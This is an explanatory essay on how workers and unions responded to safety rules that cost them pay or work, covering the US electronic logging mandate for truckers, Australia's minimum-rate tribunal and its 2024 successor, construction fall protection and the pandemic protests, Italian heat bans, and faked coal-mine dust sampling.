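Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the small carriers in a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Operations Management*. They used four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. They compared changes in the small carriers' records with changes at eight large carriers that had installed electronic logs years earlier. The requirement changed little for those eight, so any change in their records probably came from something else, such as the weather or the economy.

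As the government expected, carriers with a single truck committed fewer hours violations, with a drop of 43 percent according to a summary by the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often, rose by 26 percent. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have increased.

The researchers think drivers made up for lost hours by driving faster. A roadside officer can now easily check a driver's hours, but the device doesn't stop the driver from speeding, and he still earns more for every extra mile. Our trucker would have to average about 71 miles an hour to cover in 11 hours the distance he used to cover in 13.

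Figures from earlier versions of the study still circulate, and they differ:

| Version | Owner-drivers' unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 draft, as Land Line reported it | up 23.4% to 33.3% | 2,290 to 3,266 more a year |
| Simple counts, MHL News | up 43.4% | up 11.6% for owner-drivers |
| Journal version, University of Arkansas | up 26% | no fall at small carriers, perhaps a rise |

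OOIDA's own magazine, Land Line, published *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn't improved* (2019). The simple counts come from the researchers' article in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and compare 2017 with 2018 without adjusting for anything else that changed. Large carriers' unsafe driving violations also rose, by 6.5 percent, so some of the increase among owner-drivers probably had nothing to do with the device. The University of Arkansas press release for the published paper, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, still repeats the 11.6 percent rise in crashes, but the journal summary is more cautious and a better guide.

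This may undermine the government's forecast less than it seems to. In the draft, the researchers counted about 1,717 truck crashes a week before the requirement, or some 89,000 a year. If the government was counting the same kind of crash, it expected a fall of only about 2 percent, which a study with less than nine months of data from after the change could easily miss. But the effect should have been larger among small carriers, which had the most illegal hours to give up, and the researchers found no sign of it there.

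The study also lacked a direct count of the miles that small carriers drove, and relied on national freight volumes and carrier registrations instead. If small carriers won a bigger share of the freight in 2018, some of their extra violations and crashes would reflect more driving. The improvement in hours compliance may be overstated too, because officers don't find hours violations when they skip the check. In an OOIDA Foundation survey from before the requirement, 34 percent of members with electronic logs said that an officer had passed up checking their hours.

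One critic found that speeding violations across the industry were sharply lower in the eight months after strict enforcement began than in the eight months before (CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*). He credited the tracking systems that companies often buy with their electronic logs. He may well be right about drivers whose managers watch their speed, but his explanation has little bearing on owner-drivers, who manage themselves. The two periods also cover different seasons.

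National death rates can't settle the dispute either. Fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4 percent between 2016 and 2020, but the death rate for people in trucks had been rising for years before the device arrived.

### Repeal, flexible hours and fake co-drivers

Nearly nine years later, the device is still required and OOIDA still wants to get rid of it. When the second Trump administration asked how it could deregulate freight transport, OOIDA told the Transportation Department that no data showed the device reduced crashes. It also said the device had cost $1.8 billion, most of it borne by small businesses. ATA urged the department to keep the requirement, saying violations such as driving too long had fallen by more than half.

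A newer group, the Federation of Professional Truckers, went further in early 2026 by asking FMCSA to let drivers across the industry go back to paper logs, with training, random audits by carriers, and expulsion from the scheme for anyone who breaks the hours limits (FreightWaves' *FMCSA taking comments on industry-wide ELD exemption*). Overdrive's *Federation of Professional Truckers explains ELD exemption push with FMCSA, future plans* reports that the group has also petitioned to abolish the 11-hour driving limit, so this group, at least, opposes the limit as well as the logging device.

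The administration has given truckers several changes they wanted, but not repeal. In May, FMCSA (2026) reported that it had confirmed the exemption for older trucks and dropped a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles. A final rule in June ended the requirement to keep the device's manual in the cab.

The agency is also testing more flexible hours in two pilot programmes. One lets drivers pause the 14-hour window. The other lets them split their 10 hours of rest into two periods, as long as they spend at least five hours in a row in the sleeper berth. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026), nine drivers tried the split rest periods in the spring, and both programmes will open to more drivers in 2027. A driver stuck at a warehouse could pause the window and still drive his 11 hours, but he would finish his day later, perhaps more tired, and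 he still wouldn't be paid for the wait.

Some people falsify electronic logs by inventing a co-driver and assigning the extra hours to him. Some device suppliers change the records themselves, and an inspector told a trade newspaper that the altered logs usually look perfect. In November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Manufacturers currently certify their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations wants independent testers to do it instead. It cites an analysis that found a 56 percent higher crash rate among fleets caught tampering. That doesn't prove that long hours caused the extra crashes, since a fleet that falsifies its logs may also neglect brake maintenance.

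OOIDA also supported the removals (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). The group has long complained that its members buy devices that malfunction. A driver like Bill would also welcome the removals.

### Income and safety

The owner-drivers were protecting their income, and they said so. Their safety argument also had some merit, because the evidence since 2017 supports two of their predictions. The electronic logging device has not visibly reduced small carriers' crashes, and drivers do seem to have started rushing. Their claim that rigid hours make drivers more tired is plausible, but the crash data can't test it.

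Opponents of the device were right about it, but they may still be wrong about what should replace it. If drivers speed because their hours are fixed, one obvious response is to limit their speed, which OOIDA also opposes. When the 2019 draft came out, OOIDA's foundation warned that safety advocates might use the findings to argue for speed limiters. FMCSA agrees with OOIDA that trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic are dangerous, so there is a safety case against limiters. But limiting both hours and speed would also cap what a driver paid by the mile can earn in a day.

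American truckers have been exempt from federal overtime rules since the 1930s. OOIDA's most persuasive proposal is to end that exemption, and Pugh asked the Senate to do so, partly because the exemption leaves warehouses with no financial reason to load trucks quickly. If drivers were paid for waiting, they would have less reason to rush afterwards, although an overtime law for employees wouldn't by itself cover owner-drivers. Australia went further and set minimum pay for owner-drivers, and many of them fought that too.

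## A minimum rate that Australian owner-drivers fought

From July 2012 to April 2016, Australia had a Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal, which could set truckers' pay to make the roads safer. The idea was that low pay pushes truckers into dangerous driving, so a minimum rate protects them and everyone near them. The tribunal set minimum rates for owner-drivers only once, and those rates lasted two weeks.

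### Why pay might be a safety matter

The tribunal's supporters trace unsafe driving to the customer. *Compromising Road Transport Supply Chain Regulation* (Rawling, Johnstone and Nossar, 2017) describes how big supermarket chains typically dictate the price and delivery times of their freight. A transport company that accepts those terms often passes work to a smaller firm for less money, and that firm may pass it to an owner-driver for even less. If he refuses the rate, he loses the job. To make his truck payments, he may drive longer and faster, put off maintenance and load during his rest breaks. A manager at Coles, one of the two dominant chains, told the tribunal that his performance targets included cutting transport costs by 5 percent in a year.

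If this is right, a minimum rate is a protective rule even though it doesn't regulate driving. In 2000 a parliamentary committee heard from a long-distance driver who had "never ever worked harder to try and make nothing," but the committee thought governments could do little about freight rates. In 2008 the National Transport Commission, a government advisory body, found enough evidence linking pay to speeding, long hours and drug use to propose a system of safe rates, according to *Bills Digest no. 109, 2015–16* (Pyburne, 2016), a briefing for members of parliament. A Labor government created the tribunal four years later.

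Rawling and colleagues rely heavily on two American studies. At one large trucking company, drivers whose rate per mile was 10 percent higher were 40 percent less likely to crash. The other study found a much smaller effect, with crash rates 9.2 percent lower for every 10 percent increase in pay. In 2014 Jaguar Consulting reviewed the research for a new conservative government that wanted to abolish the tribunal. Its review discussed four studies of pay and crashes. Two found a small effect and two found a large one, but in one of the studies that found a large effect, safety got worse again above a certain level of pay. The studies that found a direct link covered only employees. Research on owner-drivers found that they were as safe as employees, or safer.

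The larger estimates are also doubtful because a company that pays well can hire and keep the best drivers, so its low crash rate may partly reflect who works there. If every company had to pay more, they couldn't all have the best drivers. A higher rate per kilometre also makes each extra kilometre more tempting. Paying for waiting and rest has a more predictable effect, because a driver no longer loses money by stopping. Jaguar concluded that a link between pay and safety was likely but that its size was "highly uncertain," which seems fair.

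### How the 2016 order worked

The tribunal issued its order on December 18, 2015, to take effect on April 4, 2016. The order covered self-employed drivers who carried goods for supermarket chains or worked long distances (interstate trips of more than 200 kilometres or return trips of more than 500). It applied to some 35,000 to 39,000 owner-drivers, about half of those in road freight, according to the small business ombudsman's *Inquiry into the effect of the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal’s Payments Order* (2016). It exempted drivers carrying fuel, waste, cash or port containers.

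The order set minimum rates per hour and per kilometre, which depended on the type of truck, the type of trailer and who supplied the trailer. The tribunal started from the accounting firm KPMG's estimates of what each kind of truck cost to run, but lowered some of them. Whoever hired the driver had to pay the hourly rate for all the time the job required, including loading, refuelling, each compulsory 30-minute rest break and the waits at warehouses for which most American truckers earn nothing.

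Companies further up the chain had duties too. Typically, a supermarket gave its freight to a major transport company, which gave it to a smaller firm, which hired the driver. The supermarket and the major company each had to audit the smaller firm every year and report any underpayment the firm failed to fix.

But the order set no rates for employed drivers. They already had minimum pay under industry-wide awards, so the tribunal was partly extending similar protection to owner-drivers. Owner-drivers, though, compete for customers with fleets that employ their drivers. Suppose an owner-driver charges A$1,000 for a trip, a fleet charges A$1,100, and the order sets a minimum of A$1,200 for the owner-driver. If his customer stays, he earns A$200 more. But the customer can now save A$100 by switching to the fleet, in which case the owner-driver loses the whole A$1,000.

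An owner-driver in Tasmania told the ombudsman's inquiry that he had barely been getting by, and sometimes ran at a loss. He calculated that the order would make him A$300 a day better off, but he got no work while it was in force and lost between A$5,000 and A$6,000 in 14 days.

Mixed loads and return trips made the problem worse. After a long delivery, an owner-driver often carries a cheap load home rather than drive back empty. Drivers understood the order to require them to charge the full rate for that load, and to charge each customer the full rate when several customers' goods shared a truck. A retired farmer gave the example of a driver who collects cattle from three saleyards in a day and has to charge the full rate at each. In April, the Fair Work Ombudsman, the workplace regulator that had to enforce the order, was still discussing with industry groups how the order applied to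 part loads.

Rawling and colleagues concede that leaving out employee fleets was a structural flaw, but they say the claim that the tribunal was trying to price owner-drivers out is "ill-founded". They are probably right about the tribunal's intentions, but a driver whose customer switches to a fleet still loses the work.

### From the order to repeal

The tribunal had been consulting since February 2014, but three-quarters of the people who answered the ombudsman's survey first heard of the order after it was published. In March 2016 the tribunal received 39 applications to change the order, most asking for a delay. It considered postponing the start to January 2017 and held hearings over the Easter weekend, but on April 1 it decided to go ahead.

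The same day, a Federal Court judge stayed the order, and the employment minister released two reviews that criticised the tribunal. On April 7 a full bench of the court lifted the stay, and the order took effect at 4.15 that afternoon. The Fair Work Ombudsman announced on April 15 that it would not pursue early breaches. On April 18 a truck convoy drove through Canberra to Parliament House. Both houses voted that day to abolish the tribunal, and its orders lapsed on April 21.

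The Australian Trucking Association, an industry lobby, led that convoy, according to Trucksales' *Trucking industry rallies against RSRT* (2016). The association's chief executive complained of a "two-tier payment system" that still let large fleets, but not owner-drivers, negotiate their rates. Another association, NatRoad, whose members range from owner-drivers to large fleets, had been campaigning since at least January and organised at least two convoys to Canberra. The employers' body Ai Group and two of the country's biggest transport companies, Linfox and Toll, went to court to stop the order.

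Owner-drivers and large carriers opposed each other in the American dispute over electronic logging devices, but here they were allies. That is odd if the order was about to move freight from owner-drivers to large carriers. The most likely explanation is that large carriers also hire owner-drivers. The order would have made these subcontractors more expensive and added audits. One driver's hirer admitted that it already paid close to the new minimum but did not want the paperwork needed to prove it.

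Rawling and colleagues argue that owner-drivers were reacting to threats from the companies that gave them work. If so, these threats resembled closure threats, in which an employer warns that a rule will shut the workplace. But companies were already acting on their threats. Some wrote to tell subcontractors that they would stop using them from April 4. A Queensland driver told the inquiry that he had no work for three weeks and was back on the road the day after the tribunal was abolished. Many owner-drivers had large debts on their trucks and made a marginal living, as The Conversation's *Controversial history of Road Safety Tribunal shows minimum pay was doomed* pointed out, so even a short gap in work could be serious. The article urged the government to help them through the change, but the government abolished the tribunal instead.

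The campaign also exaggerated. In a petition it promoted, NatRoad claimed that the new rates were at least 30 percent above market rates, although it had previously given a lower figure. The head of a contractors' lobby warned that nearly 50,000 drivers could go bankrupt, which was more drivers than the order covered.

Rawling and colleagues reply that the freight would still have needed trucks and drivers. This is a good argument against predictions of mass bankruptcy, but the trucks could have belonged to fleets instead of owner-drivers. Many owner-drivers at the inquiry's forums agreed that rates were too low, and one small operator said the order had good aspects but "needed to apply across the board and be fair." Like Bill, they might have accepted a rule that also bound their competitors.

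### Two government reviews

The ombudsman's inquiry concluded that the order had made owner-drivers uncompetitive and discriminated against them, and that governments should not use pay rates to improve truck safety. It drew on evidence from 122 people at public forums, 138 survey responses and 40 submissions. Some participants described debts and strained marriages, several spoke of suicides, and others reported no financial effect. The ombudsman is an advocate for small business and took all these accounts at face value. They leave little doubt that some drivers lost work, but they don't establish how many, or whether customers would have come back had the order lasted. They are also a weak basis for rejecting pay rates as a safety measure in general.

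The accounting firm PwC wrote the other influential review, one of the two that the minister released on April 1. PwC expected the tribunal's orders to reduce crashes, but thought their costs would significantly outweigh any safety benefits. Some years earlier, PwC had advised the Labor government that there were "valid economic grounds" for a tribunal that set pay where there was evidence that doing so would improve safety. Rawling and colleagues object that a government should put safety ahead of costs to business, but that argument would justify any safety rule, whatever it cost. A better objection is that nobody knew how strongly pay affected crashes, so PwC's estimate of the safety benefits was bound to be unreliable.

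Neither review could measure the order's effect on safety, since it lasted two weeks and the regulator never enforced it. New South Wales offers a longer test of whether owner-drivers can survive a minimum rate. Many who do local work there have had one since 1979, and according to Rawling and colleagues it has caused no major trouble for the trade. But local work probably involves fewer of the cheap return loads that made the national order awkward.

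### The union's convoy

Truckers also protested in favour of the rates. After the abolition, the Transport Workers' Union held a day of action to bring them back. More than 240 trucks crossed the Sydney Harbour Bridge, 50 vehicles crossed the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, and drivers near Adelaide slowed down on a freeway (SBS News' *Truck drivers hold nationwide protest*). At the Adelaide rally, Sue Posnakidis spoke about her brother John, who died in a truck crash in 2010. She said the driver who hit him was tired and inexperienced and was driving with faulty brakes. The Australian Trucking Association replied that the tribunal had raised owner-drivers' costs by more than 20 percent, and that the evidence linking minimum rates to road safety was tenuous.

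The union's leader, Tony Sheldon, said thousands of its members were owner-drivers and supported the order. Nobody seems to have counted how many owner-drivers were on each side. An owner-driver whose customer had no cheaper alternative could expect a raise, while one who competed with fleets could expect to lose work, so both could understand the order correctly and still disagree about it.

Employed drivers also had an economic interest in the rates. Owner-drivers who charge low rates hold down employees' pay, and a minimum that applied only to owner-drivers would have sent work to the fleets that employ union members. This interest doesn't make the union's safety argument wrong, and the union still makes it, most recently during a 24-hour strike in September 2026, when it called pay 10 to 30 percent below industry standards "a deadly recipe" for longer and harder work (Transport Workers'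 Union's *Largest ever road transport strikes for a fair future*).

### The 2024 law

Labor returned to government in 2022, and in 2024 parliament passed a law giving the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, new powers over road transport. Since August 26 that year, the Commission has been able to set minimum standards for self-employed truckers. It can also make contractual chain orders, which can bind every business from the customer who sends the freight down to the driver.

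The law answers the main complaints about the 2016 order almost point by point, as the provisions quoted in the Fair Work Commission's *Application by Transport Workers’ Union of Australia* (2026) show:

| Complaint in 2016 | Rule for contractual chain orders |
|---|---|
| The trade had less than four months to prepare | Normally at least 12 months between the draft and the start |
| The rates didn't suit part loads and return trips | The Commission must consider how the trade handles both |
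| Owner-drivers would lose work to fleets | No order that would unduly harm owner-drivers' viability or competitiveness |
| The tribunal didn't reach owner-drivers | The Commission must engage with those affected and consult an industry advisory group |
| People moving house interstate could count as hirers | Private deliveries are excluded |

The change of government most simply explains why the law passed, since Labor had created the old tribunal and defended it in 2016. The new design better explains why former opponents are now taking part. In February 2025 the union, NatRoad, Ai Group and the National Road Freighters Association attended a meeting to advise on the first proposed chain order (Fair Work Commission's *Meeting record* (2025)). That December, the Australian Trucking Association (2025), which had led the convoy against the old tribunal, told the Commission it favoured an order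 requiring payment within 30 days and yearly reviews of rates.

An order on fuel costs came first. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026, the wholesale price of diesel in Australia rose from 165 to 311 cents a litre in a month. On April 2 the union and an industry organisation jointly applied for an order making customers cover the increase. Parliament had just changed the law so that the Commission could skip the long notice period in an emergency. The order took effect on April 21, ten years to the day after the old tribunal's orders lapsed.

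NatRoad and Ai Group complained that the process was rushed. The Australian Trucking Association objected to a clause requiring customers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies they hire also raise owner-drivers' rates. The Commission kept the clause but exempted small businesses outside trucking, according to the association's *Fair Work Commission issues mandatory fuel cost recovery order*.

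These objections are much narrower than those of 2016, probably because fleets also stand to gain this time. The 2016 order raised what fleets had to pay their subcontractors but gave fleets no right to recover the increase from their own customers. The fuel order requires payments to rise at each stage of the chain, so both fleets and owner-drivers can recover their fuel costs (Ai Group, *Road transport contractual chain order for fuel cost recovery issued*). Faster payment would also help both.

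By August 2026 the union wanted payment within 21 days, and the Commission was about to consider the application (Ai Group's *Update on TWU application for a road transport contractual chain order*). That month the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Fair Work Commission orders* listed the fuel order and another for app-based delivery workers, but no general minimum rate for truckers. The union has also applied for minimum standards in trucking. If those include a minimum rate for owner-drivers, the Commission will face the same question that divided the trade in 2016: whether owner-drivers can charge more without losing their customers to fleets.

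## Construction workers and rules that slow or stop the job

A roofer who wears a harness when his rivals don't has much the same problem as an owner-driver who must charge more than a fleet, because the customer can hire somebody cheaper. Builders also face rules that stop work altogether, and have reacted to them in opposite ways. In Melbourne in 2021, some attacked their own union's office over a vaccine requirement. In Massachusetts in 2020, construction unions told members to walk off sites that the governor wanted open.

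### How much time a harness costs

Falls, slips or trips caused about four-fifths of the 124 on-the-job deaths at American roofing contractors in 2022, according to Roofing Contractor's *Fall Protection Measures Reduce Roofing Injury Risk*.

Putting on a harness takes little time. Akter and Smith-Jackson (2015), in *Effects of Context on Performance Times in Residential Roofing*, timed 64 people with roofing experience on model roofs, half indoors and half outdoors. The outdoor group took about two minutes on average to put the harness on and 25 seconds to take it off. Everyone wore a harness, so the experiment can't show how much a harness slows roofing. But earlier studies the researchers cite found that workers spend a lot of time adjusting the rope, which they have to do all day.

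Some builders deny that fall protection slows them down. In 2019 consultants held focus groups with 11 supervisors and workers from small house-building firms in Saskatchewan, and interviewed ten more people from such firms and five industry representatives. Participants said that safety measures add no time once a crew is used to them, according to the Saskatchewan Workers' Compensation Board's *Focus Groups & Industry Interviews* (2019). Some industry representatives said that harnesses speed up the work, because roofers stop worrying about falling. But if that were generally true, it would be hard to explain why so many crews work without harnesses.

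### Who goes without

Small firms use less fall protection. The *Review of the Campaign to Prevent Falls in Construction* reports that residential roofers are more likely than commercial roofers to work for an employer with fewer than ten workers. Residential roofers' employers are also less likely to provide fall protection, and generally don't insist on it. For *Investigation of Fall Protection for Residential Roof Construction and Repair in Hawaii* (1997), Johnson inspected four sites where a builder was working for a single homeowner, and none complied with the rules. Compliance was better on large private developments and best on public projects, where the owner kept a close watch.

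There is much less evidence on pay. Researchers don't seem to have compared harness use between roofers paid by the piece and those paid by the hour, which would be the obvious test. Officials of the Hawaiian roofers' union told Johnson that non-union contractors typically paid by output and that this encouraged workers to skimp on safety. She also surveyed 23 carpenters and roofers, all but one of them apprentices. They ranked productivity as the main reason for not using fall protection, ahead of discomfort.

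But the unions handed out her questionnaires, and their contracts forbade piece pay, so most of these apprentices probably earned hourly wages, and something other than piece pay must have hurried them. The union officials blamed contractors who allowed no time to put up scaffolding. In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, workers in Massachusetts said they had to rush, often so that their supervisors could collect bonuses for finishing early. In Saskatchewan, small builders had to offer homeowners a low fixed price, then cut corners to make money.

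This makes the hourly roofer from the first example less secure than he seemed. The harness doesn't reduce his pay, but it slows the work, and his boss can press him to leave it off. Subcontracting adds to the pressure because the subcontractor earns more by finishing sooner. *Subcontracting and occupational health and safety in the residential building industry* (Mayhew and Quinlan, 1997) linked the practice to worse safety in Australian and British house building.

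Minimum-wage law limits how much roofers who really are on piece pay lose when the job slows. *Understanding Piece Rate Compensation*, a guide from Florida's roofing trade association, FRSA, gives the example of a roofer who needs 50 hours to complete $400 of piecework. He has earned $8 an hour, 25 cents below the state minimum at the time, so his employer owes him the difference. A roofer whose earnings stay above the minimum bears the whole loss himself.

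Some roofers dislike the equipment itself. Oregon's safety agency proposed a $39,000 penalty for J&K Roofing in 2023, after inspectors found a worker on a church roof without fall protection. The company's president said the crew wore their harnesses when managers checked earlier that day and unhooked once the managers left. He called them fantastic roofers who "really just hate wearing their fall protection." He had already fired two crews for the same thing, but they knew they could find another job the next day (Gray (2023), in *Oregon OSHA Fine for Contractor Highlights Struggles of Roofing Safety*). He was appealing the citation on grounds of employee misconduct, so he had a reason to blame the crew. He also planned monthly bonuses for workers who photographed themselves wearing the equipment each day. If the crews keep unhooking despite the bonus, lost time was not their main objection.

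Interviews with builders in Tehran also suggest that pay is not the main reason they go without safety harnesses. *Identification and classification of factors affecting the non-use of safety harness* grouped 27 reasons under design, comfort, management and attitudes. The most influential were awkward design and a belief that harnesses don't work.

Builders can object to the rules without wanting to abolish them. Of the 19 workers who answered Johnson's question about when a roof needs guardrails, nets or harnesses, 18 said always or above a certain slope. Among construction managers, 29 percent said never. The remedies the workers favoured most were stricter enforcement and subsidised equipment. Most of the workers also said they complied always or most of the time, which is hard to believe because Johnson's inspections found typical compliance to be between "sometimes" and "seldom."

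The Saskatchewan builders said similar things. Most admitted that they had worked without protection at some point, often for a quick task. Yet many wanted companies to fire people who refused to use it, and some thought that firms that skimped on safety training should not be able to underbid firms that didn't. Their views resemble those of Bill, the trucker who would accept a limit if it applied to everybody.

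### The attack on the union office in Melbourne

On September 16, 2021, the Australian state of Victoria gave construction workers a week to get a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, book one for no later than October 2, or obtain a medical exemption. It also closed the tearooms on building sites. Crews protested the next day by setting up tables and chairs in the street, and their union, the CFMEU, sympathised.

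The union had urged members to get vaccinated but opposed making them do so. Its state secretary, John Setka, called the requirement unfortunate in a radio interview, but added that "it is what it is." Activists turned the remark into memes, and many people online came to see him as a traitor, according to The Conversation's *What are the protests against Victoria's construction union all about?*

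Just before nine on Monday, September 20, about a dozen construction workers were standing outside the union's office. An anti-lockdown group began promoting the protest at ten, and by midday hundreds of people had arrived (SBS, *Experts say the far-right and anti-vaxxers are infiltrating industry protests*, 2021). When Setka tried to speak to them, some threw bottles and a crate at him. He retreated inside, and part of the crowd tried to break in. That night the state closed building sites in Melbourne and several other areas for two weeks. On Tuesday up to 2,000 people marched through the city and onto a motorway bridge, and police arrested 62, according to ABC News' *Police label protesters 'cowards' as 62 arrested*.

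The union blamed neo-Nazis and said that only a minority of Monday's crowd were members. But senior union figures told a journalist that 80 to 90 percent of the crowd were construction workers. Both claims could be true. Fleming (2021) estimates in *Constructing a narrative* that the union had about 30,000 members in Victoria, which had at least 250,000 construction workers. At that rate, about 88 percent of a random crowd of the state's construction workers would have been non-members.

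High-visibility clothing is poor evidence that a protester was a building worker, because advertisements for the protest encouraged outsiders to wear it and "blend in." Crikey reports that conspiracy theorists and far-right figures joined the crowd during the day. The Strategist's *What's wrong with calling the Melbourne protests 'far right'?* (2021) found little sign that known far-right groups had organised the protests. Most likely, building workers started Monday's protest, and outsiders made up a growing share of it as it became violent.

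The state closed the sites only after Monday's attack, so lost pay from the shutdown cannot explain it. Unvaccinated workers risked losing their jobs, but they could keep them by getting a free vaccine. They objected to the vaccine or to being forced to take it, and a raise would not have resolved either objection. According to University of Melbourne data cited by Crikey, 37 percent of construction and utilities workers were vaccine-hesitant, the highest share of any industry.

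Tuesday's march is harder to interpret. By then thousands of workers, many of them already vaccinated, had lost two weeks' work, and the crowd was about four times as large. The anti-lockdown groups organising the protests now demanded that the sites reopen (Junkee, *How Did Melbourne's Tradie Protests Get Tangled Up With Right-Wing Extremists?*, 2021). But the marchers were still shouting about vaccines, and even a sympathetic account in The Spectator Australia describes opposition to forced vaccination as the march's one central theme. Nobody surveyed the crowd. Lost pay may well have brought some people out, but it was probably a secondary motive.

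During the closure, the federal government paid A$750 a week to workers who lost at least 20 hours of work and A$450 to those who lost between eight and 20 hours, or a full day. The state mentioned this support when it announced the closure (Premier of Victoria's *Construction Industry To Shut Down For Two Weeks* (2021)). But the payments were flat, and people in the industry regularly work 50 to 60 hours a week to make up for slack periods, according to Green Left's *Behind the attack on the CFMEU office* (2021). A builder who normally earned A$2,000 a week would have lost A$1,250 of it even with the higher payment.

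Many self-employed builders had to wait longer for help. On October 2, three days before the sites reopened, the state offered A$2,000 to sole traders registered for sales tax, with applications to open mid-month (Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Goes It Alone To Back Construction Industry* (2021)). Sites reopened at no more than a quarter of capacity, and only to workers who had received a first vaccine dose, according to SBS's *COVID-19 update*.

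### The walkout in Massachusetts

In March 2020, Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker allowed construction to continue during the pandemic. Boston and Somerville had already halted most building and refused to lift their orders (WGBH's *Some Communities Defy Baker's Construction Order* (2020)). The state's Building Trades Council, which represents more than 75,000 workers, then asked Baker to suspend all non-essential projects until the end of April. "I just see a train wreck coming," its president told CBS News (*Coronavirus Crisis*). A worker told CBS News that most sites had no hand-washing stations.

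Without waiting for the governor, the carpenters' union leader, Tom Flynn, notified employers on April 2 that he was directing members to stop work from April 6 because the sites had become "abnormally dangerous" (NASRCC's *Carpenters to stop working in Massachusetts* (2020)). The phrase echoes a federal labour law under which people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions are not on strike.

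The union said almost all of its roughly 10,000 members in the state were refusing to work (WBUR, 2020). The painters' union gave its members a similar order that day. The Boston Herald's *Coronavirus concerns prompt second construction union to walk off Massachusetts jobs* (2020) put the two unions' total at nearly 17,000. Because members were following an instruction, these figures don't show that each of them chose to give up pay.

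It is unclear how much of that pay they recovered. Congress had just added $600 a week to state unemployment benefits, but states normally refuse benefits to people who turn down available work, and the governor had kept these sites open. Australian builders sent home by the state had a clearer claim to support than American builders who stopped work on their union's instructions.

More generous income support therefore doesn't explain why builders in Massachusetts wanted their sites closed. Timing probably matters more, because in April 2020 the virus was new and staying home was the main protection against it, while Melbourne's builders had worked through much of the pandemic. The unions also wanted different things, and Setka was proud of having kept his members working. The Massachusetts unions chose to stop, whereas the Victorian government announced its vaccine requirement without consulting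 the union, according to Green Left.

### Italy's heat bans

Most Italian regions now stop outdoor work on the hottest afternoons. In Lazio, the region around Rome, the ban runs from 12:30 to 4 p.m. on days when an online map rates the heat risk as high (Regione Lazio (2026)). The map comes from Worklimate, a public research project on heat and work. Five regions had such bans in late June 2025, according to Worklimate's *Report caldo e lavoro n.3* (2025). By August 2026, 18 regions had adopted measures on working in the heat and a nineteenth had guidelines (Worklimate (2026)). The measures mainly cover farming, plant nurseries and construction, though some extend to quarries, warehouses and delivery riders.

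Employees can get 80 percent of their lost hourly wages from a wage fund, the *cassa integrazione*. Their employer applies for it when a public order stops work. The employer can also apply when the site's safety officer stops work at other hours because the temperature is above 35°C (LiveUniversity, 2024). The fund is a form of pay protection, a provision that makes up workers' earnings when a safety rule stops the job. A builder on €12 an hour who misses three and a half hours loses €42 in wages and gets €33.60 back, so the ban costs him €8.40 that day.

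Unions have pushed for more of these bans. In June 2025 the building and farm workers' unions in Sicily asked the region to renew a ban that had expired the previous August (Worklimate, *Report caldo e lavoro n.2*, 2025). Unions in several other regions campaigned for their own bans. By July 2026 strikes over heat were becoming more common. Workers and unions were demanding breaks, different hours, stricter inspections and use of the wage fund (Worklimate, *Report caldo e lavoro*, 2026).

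The unions object to the missing 20 percent of pay, but they haven't turned against the bans. In its statement *Caldo estremo e stress termico* (2026), USB, one of Italy's more militant unions, calls the 80 percent rate inadequate and threatens to strike. It wants work to stop nationwide on full pay during the hottest hours, including indoor work where ventilation is poor. The wage fund probably makes that position easier to hold, though the Massachusetts unions stopped work with much less certainty about pay.

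A worker can't collect from the fund unless his employer applies. In one summer, only 22 percent of building firms in the Sicilian province of Syracuse and 12 percent in Enna applied because of heat, according to a union count in SiracusaOggi's *Emergenza caldo nei cantieri edili, il sindacato*. The union blamed indifferent employers. Some firms may have started earlier in the day, but others probably kept people working in the heat. For the second half of 2026, the government has suspended the usual time limits for construction firms and the extra contribution they pay when they use the fund, which makes applying more attractive (Certifico).

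Nobody has yet shown that the bans prevent many injuries. At the end of summer 2025, Worklimate's *Report caldo e lavoro* found no clear relationship between the dates the bans began and the number of heat cases in the news. This is a weak test because newspapers report only a small fraction of heat injuries, which researchers estimate at thousands a year. Worklimate concluded that the bans were useful but needed stricter inspections.

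Some of the lost work can move to another time of day. Piedmont's 2026 order recommends that towns consider relaxing their noise rules so that crews can work in cooler hours (ANCE Piemonte's *Ordinanza regionale contingibile e urgente in materia di tutela dei lavoratori* (2026)). A crew that starts at five in the morning can work seven and a half hours before the ban begins and lose almost no pay, though the early noise disturbs the neighbours' sleep.

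## Miners who hid illness and miners who defended asbestos

While heat can make a builder ill within an hour, mine dust takes years to damage the lungs, and until then only an air sample or a medical examination can reveal the danger. Companies have faked the samples and miners have hidden their illnesses to keep the work going. In Quebec, miners who had gone on strike over asbestos dust later campaigned to keep selling asbestos.

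### Faked dust samples

Coal dust scars the lungs and can cause black lung, which has no cure. American law limits the dust in underground coal mines to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Before 2016, the limit had been 2 milligrams for decades. To measure the dust, a miner traditionally wore a pump on his belt that drew air through a filter for eight hours, and a government laboratory then weighed the dust on the filter. Mining companies did most of this sampling themselves.

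The easiest way to cheat is to put the pump in cleaner air. Suppose a miner works for eight hours in air with 3 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. An accurate sample would show that the mine had broken the old limit. But if the pump hangs for four hours in air with 0.5 milligrams while the miner keeps working, the average comes to 1.75 and the mine passes. Newer monitors display the reading during the shift, but a company can still hand the monitor to somebody with a less dusty job.

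Federal prosecutors alleged this kind of cheating at Upper Big Branch, the West Virginia mine that exploded in 2010. Pathologists had enough lung tissue from 24 of the 29 victims to look for black lung, and found it in 17. The autopsies suggest that official samples had missed a lot of dust somewhere. They don't prove that Upper Big Branch faked its samples, because the disease builds up over a career, often in several mines.

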